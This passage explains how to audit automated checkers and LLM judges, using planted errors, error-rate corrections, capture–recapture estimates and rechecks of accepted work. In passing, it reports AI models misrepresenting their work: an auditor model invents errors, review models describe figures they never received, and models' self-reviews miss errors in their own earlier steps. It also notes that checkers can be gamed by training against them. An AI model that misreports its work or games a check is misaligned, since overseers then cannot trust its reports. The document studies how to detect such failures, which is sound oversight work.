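independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli picked the best judge after seeing the answers, which an operator without labelled examples can't do. Many of the items were also ones on which people disagree, so the 9% may not carry over to clearer material.

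Judges with similar accuracy can still complement each other if they make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) makes this point about two systems with tied scores, where comparing accuracy alone would hide the benefit of combining them. A checker with a different anchor is more likely to fail on different items. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict program and a small LLM judge graded the same 400 mathematics responses. They disagreed on 59, all of which only the judge accepted. The judge tended to credit unfinished work, while the program often failed to recognise correct answers in an unusual form. An operator could accept the responses that both accept and run the deeper check on the 59.

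If the first checker lacks the evidence, neither more effort nor another model with the same information is likely to help much. Zhou and Lin's three small models, judging scientific claims from memory, accepted 21% of the false ones, and three much larger models accepted 23%. When the larger models rechecked the claims they had accepted with the abstract of the relevant paper in hand, the figure fell to 1%.

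## How can an auditor test whether a checker looks deep enough?

To set the depth of a check, an operator needs the checker's recall, its false alarm rate and the base rate. The checker's own verdicts reveal none of these, because an accepted near miss looks just like an accepted correct output in the records. An audit measures them by giving the checker errors that the auditor already knows about:

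1. Collect outputs known to be correct. These are the clean parents.
2. Plant one error in a copy of each, ranging from gross to subtle.
3. Confirm that each change made the output wrong and that the checker can reach the evidence against it.
4. Mix the altered copies and their parents into ordinary work, so that neither the checker nor the person scoring its verdicts knows which is which.
5. Calculate recall for each grade of error, and the false alarm rate on the parents.
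6. Use both rates to correct the flag rate on real work.
7. Recheck a random sample of accepted real outputs as deeply as possible.

### Where recall collapses

Suppose an auditor takes 100 sound citations and makes five altered copies of each. These results are invented:

| Planted change | Flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|
| The cited paper does not exist | 100 |
| The cited paper is on another subject | 97 |
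| The cited paper found the opposite | 85 |
| The claim has a wrong number | 58 |
| "May reduce" has become "reduces" | 9 |
| None (clean parents) | 6 |

Recall drops sharply for the last kind of error, the deleted "may". The checker flagged nine of the altered copies but also six clean originals, so its paired discrimination is only 0.03, which could be chance. An operator concerned mainly about invented references can keep this checker, but catching overstated claims requires a deeper check.

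Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, ran a test like this on the accounts of 43 large American companies. A program changed one figure in each copy of the accounts by 0.5% to 20%, and Panda plotted the share of errors caught against the size of the change. A checker's detection threshold is the size at which it starts to catch more than half of the errors.

One of the checkers, a program with 15 accounting rules, caught about half of the errors at every size. It caught all of the errors that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of those in year-on-year comparisons. Detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure. A small change is therefore not always hard to catch, and an auditor should sort the results by type of error as well as by size.

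A checker can miss errors that seem obvious to a person. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two older models review them. Overall, the models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to compare the text with the tables and figures. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show the opposite. In the citation study by Leung and colleagues, judges caught nearly all the reversed claims, but they only had to compare one claim with one page. Alharbi's models had to review a whole manuscript without being given a particular claim to check.

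The test should also match the checker's normal workload. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a model found 50% of planted errors in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches, it also reported errors that none of the documents contained, including a "telepathic squirrel". An auditor should therefore count a catch only if the checker identifies the planted error, as Alharbi did by requiring the checker to state both where the error was and what was wrong.

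### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Software engineers have long used planted errors to test their checks. In error seeding, they add known bugs to a program and see what share the testers find. If the testers find 20 of 25 planted bugs and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real bugs, so about ten remain. In mutation testing, a program makes many slightly altered copies of the code, and engineers count how many the test suite rejects. SWE-ABS used the same idea to strengthen the tests for AI-written patches.

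Both methods assume that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Panda's experiment shows how this assumption can fail. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors, but it caught 49 after Panda rounded the altered figures, so it had found some of the errors partly from the decimals.

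An auditor may also plant errors that no checker could find. In 119 of Panda's altered accounts, the changed figure did not appear in the text shown to the models, so Panda excluded those accounts. A change may also leave the output correct, and a checker is then right to accept it.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) compares planted errors with natural ones. It audits the reasoning that language models give when looking for security flaws in C and C++ code. The models fill in a record with fixed fields, so a program can plant precise errors, such as deleting a step or swapping the order of two steps. The researchers designed 13 types of change, then had three other models list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records. All but 21 of the 41,365 errors listed matched one of the 13 types.

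This shows that the planted types occur naturally, but an audit may not plant them in natural proportions. Missing steps accounted for about 10,100 of the listed flaws, while another type accounted for only four. If an audit plants equal numbers of each type, its average recall could therefore be far from the recall on real work. The auditor should report recall for each type separately or weight the types by how often they occur. Three language models wrote the list, so it also can't include errors that all three overlooked. In Mohammadi's support-desk experiment, the agent's own mistakes followed a pattern that none of the planted faults had shown.

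### Clean parents and blind scoring

Several of Panda's models would have looked perfect if they had been tested only on altered accounts. Seven of the 14, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every altered account, but they also flagged all 43 clean ones. Two more flagged 41 of the 43 clean accounts. The models' arithmetic was usually right. For example, GPT-4.1 correctly added Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then objected that the stated total for current assets was $35.0 billion, because the simplified accounts left out the other items in that total. The prompt listed sums to check, which may have encouraged this mistake, so these rates may reflect the prompt as well as the models.

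Whoever scores the verdicts should not know which checker or prompt produced them. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a structured review prompt with a plain one. At first, the structured prompt fully identified two of eight known defects and the plain prompt none. In a new test with blind scoring, the structured prompt scored 6 of 24 and the plain prompt 5 of 24. The new test also used separate sessions, so blind scoring may not explain the whole change. Kwon also withdrew a claim that the two prompts differed in how severely they graded defects, after the difference disappeared in a blind regrading.

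### Impossible counts and ignored warnings

A fault in the software around the judge can change a verdict after the judge has given it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used an LLM judge to grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run gave these counts:

| Verdict | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
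| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, so a count of zero wrong answers was impossible. The program that read the judge's verdicts looked for the word "CORRECT" first, and "INCORRECT" contains it, so the program recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". Matching whole words fixed the bug. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend looking for impossible counts before trusting any labels, which takes a few seconds and requires no labelled examples.

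*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a larger fault of this kind in a system that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 logged conversations, usually in how the agent handled the cart or the customer's confirmation. These notes could not affect the gate, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

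An auditor who tested only the judge would have missed both faults. The auditor should therefore insert planted errors where real work enters and score the final decision. Sending one obviously wrong output all the way through would have exposed either fault.

Logs also show whether a checker used the evidence it was supposed to use. Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received. A reader might assume the models had examined those figures, but a log of the files opened, the commands run and the effort used would show that they hadn't. It could also identify reviews done without any reasoning, like those in the Django experiment. Auditors still need planted errors, because a log can't show that the checker understood what it opened.

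### What 100 clean cases can show

A checker that raises no false alarms on 100 clean cases may still have a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%, the upper limit of the usual 95% confidence interval. A checker with that rate would get through 100 clean cases without a false alarm about 2.5% of the time (0.964^100 ≈ 0.025). On 10,000 correct outputs, it would raise about 360 false alarms. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the auditor needs about 370 clean cases without a false alarm.

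To measure recall, an auditor also needs a large sample of each grade of error. If a checker catches 10 of 20 planted errors of one grade, its recall on that grade could be from 27% to 73%. If it catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. With few cases, an auditor can detect a steep drop in recall but can't tell where a gradual decline occurs.

### From a flag rate to an error rate

The share of real outputs that a checker flags is not the share that are wrong, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If w is the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then the share flagged is

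p = w·r + (1 − w)·f

Solving for w gives

w = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges and estimates recall and the false alarm rate from labelled examples.

Suppose an audit puts a checker's recall at 0.60 and its false alarm rate at 0.02, and the checker flags 8% of real outputs. The true error rate is then (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or about 10.3%. The checker misses 40% of these errors, so about 4.1% of all outputs are wrong but accepted. Of 10,000 outputs, it flags 800, about 620 of them correctly. It accepts the other 9,200, of which about 414, or 4.5%, are wrong.

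The result is accurate only if the two rates are. If the planted errors were too easy to catch and recall on real errors is only 0.40, the true error rate is 15.8%, and wrong outputs that the checker accepts make up 9.5% of all outputs, more than twice the first estimate.

When errors are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule, and the labelling model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are false, so the uncorrected rate is almost double the true one. To correct the estimate, the auditor would have to measure a false alarm rate that low accurately, which takes many thousands of clean cases.

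The formula can't recover the errors that a checker misses if it flags nothing. For the 100 conversations that the ordering system passed, p is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of zero or less even though people had found 23 defects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It sets the estimate to zero whenever the raw rate is below the false alarm rate of 3.2%. This avoids a negative rate, but the true rate may still be above zero.

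### A correction that reversed the answer

A checker's recall and false alarm rate also depend on who wrote the work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how accurately two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one LLM judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same recall and false alarm rate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for it.

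The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its recall minus its false alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this difference, so a small value greatly magnifies errors in the other terms. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

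Fiedler got better results with a method called PPI++. It takes the error rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's flag rate on all the outputs and its flag rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate depends on the labelled sample. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by about 15 points, which was still far from correct. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a judge is this poor, instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

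### Estimating the errors that nobody found

An auditor can also estimate how many errors remain by comparing two checkers on the same work. Suppose one finds 30 real errors and the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all errors, its 24 are 60% of the total, so

total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the two checkers found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

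Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one catch. The auditor needs to list the individual errors each checker found, because totals don't show the overlap.

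False alarms make the estimate too high, because a false alarm on one list is unlikely to be on the other. If four of the second checker's 24 findings were mistaken, the corrected estimate would be 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33. Someone should therefore confirm every finding before calculating the estimate.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and they are harder to correct. If there were 20 more errors that neither checker could find, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 40, although the true total would be 60.

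The Django patches show how large this effect can be. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 in common. Capture–recapture estimates a total of about 36 wrong patches. The two models found 34 between them, so an auditor would conclude that they had missed about two. There were actually 55 wrong patches, so they had missed 21.

Adding more judges would not necessarily help. In Kohli's nine-judge experiment, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The estimate from two LLM judges is therefore best treated as a minimum. A pair of checkers with different anchors should come closer to the true value.

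### Rechecking accepted work

The most direct way to find what a checker misses is to recheck a random sample of the real outputs it accepted at full depth. A specialist would read the whole paper to check a citation, and an auditor may run a program on many new inputs to check code. If 12 of 300 sampled outputs are wrong, the error rate among accepted outputs is about 4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 7%. This estimate doesn't rely on planted errors or on the Rogan–Gladen formula.

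Rechecking accepted outputs can also show whether the planted errors were realistic. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the audit's recall of 60% on planted errors implies that 4.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose a large recheck finds that 9% are wrong, or 828 of the 9,200 accepted outputs. If a review of the flagged outputs confirms 620 errors, the checker caught 620 of 1,448 real errors. Its recall on real errors is therefore 43%, which means the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones.

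*Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that for a fixed set of outputs and a fixed number flagged, recall and the error rate among accepted outputs determine each other. If an auditor calculates one from the other, the two figures therefore count as only one piece of evidence. The comparison above is informative because one figure comes from planted errors and the other from real ones.

A recheck can find only errors that show up in the material it covers. If the person rechecking a citation also reads only the abstract, the sample will look clean even if the rest of the paper contradicts the citation.

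### When the errors are beyond the auditor's skill

Planting an error is easier than finding one. An auditor who removes a necessary condition from a theorem knows where the error is, even if they could not have found it in someone else's proof. But they still have to know that the original was correct and the condition was necessary, which may take an expert.

For harder work, the auditor can use real errors that people missed at first and found later, such as the published corrections and escaped bugs in the experiments on proofs and code review. These errors take time to accumulate, and they don't include errors that nobody has noticed.

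People can also find more defects together than alone. Two annotators labelled the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent, without seeing the judge's verdicts. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. They disagreed on 8 others, and 7 of those were real defects that one annotator had missed. In another batch, one reviewer proposed defects and a second tried to refute them. Of 147 proposals, 85 survived, 22 were refuted and 40 remained unsettled. An auditor can calculate recall twice, counting the unsettled cases first as errors and then as correct, and report both figures.

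Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, uses people more sparingly. Models reason about invented worlds, including one in which force equals mass times velocity. Two LLM judges grade the answers, and a person decides any round in which they disagree on more than 25% of the verdicts. This saves labour but misses errors that both judges make, so the auditor should also check a random sample of rounds on which they agree. The judges' reliability in one invented world did not carry over to another, so there is reason to audit each kind of task separately. The models' reviews of their own work were also poor labels, because when an earlier step contained an error, the model reported none at least two thirds of the time.

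### How often to repeat the audit

An audit applies to one checker and one source of work. The auditor should repeat it when the generator, the judge, the judge's prompt or the software that runs the judge changes. Fiedler's judge had very different error rates on two models' answers to the same questions. In the support-desk experiment, the reply judge's raw recall on some faults fell after an update to the software that ran it. If developers train a model against the checker, recall can fall throughout training, so one audit at the start is not enough.

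A checker's flag rate can stay steady even as it misses more errors. Suppose the checker in the earlier example still flags 8% of outputs a year later, but a new generator makes subtler errors. This could happen if the true error rate has risen from 10.3% to 20% and recall has fallen from 60% to 32%. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong would then have more than tripled, from 4.5% to 14.8%. Rechecking a small sample of accepted outputs each week would reveal this, and the operator could then commission a new set of planted errors.

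An auditor also needs to replace the planted errors, because developers who have seen them can adjust the checker to catch every one, as they can with the public test proofs for Lean kernels.

Fiedler's checklist for publishing results from an LLM judge covers most of what a later auditor would need. It includes the judge's two error rates with confidence intervals, the size of the labelled set, whether the results are corrected, and whether the same rates were used for more than one generator. An operator who also keeps the clean parents and the log of each run can repeat the audit on a new checker and compare the two checkers case by case.
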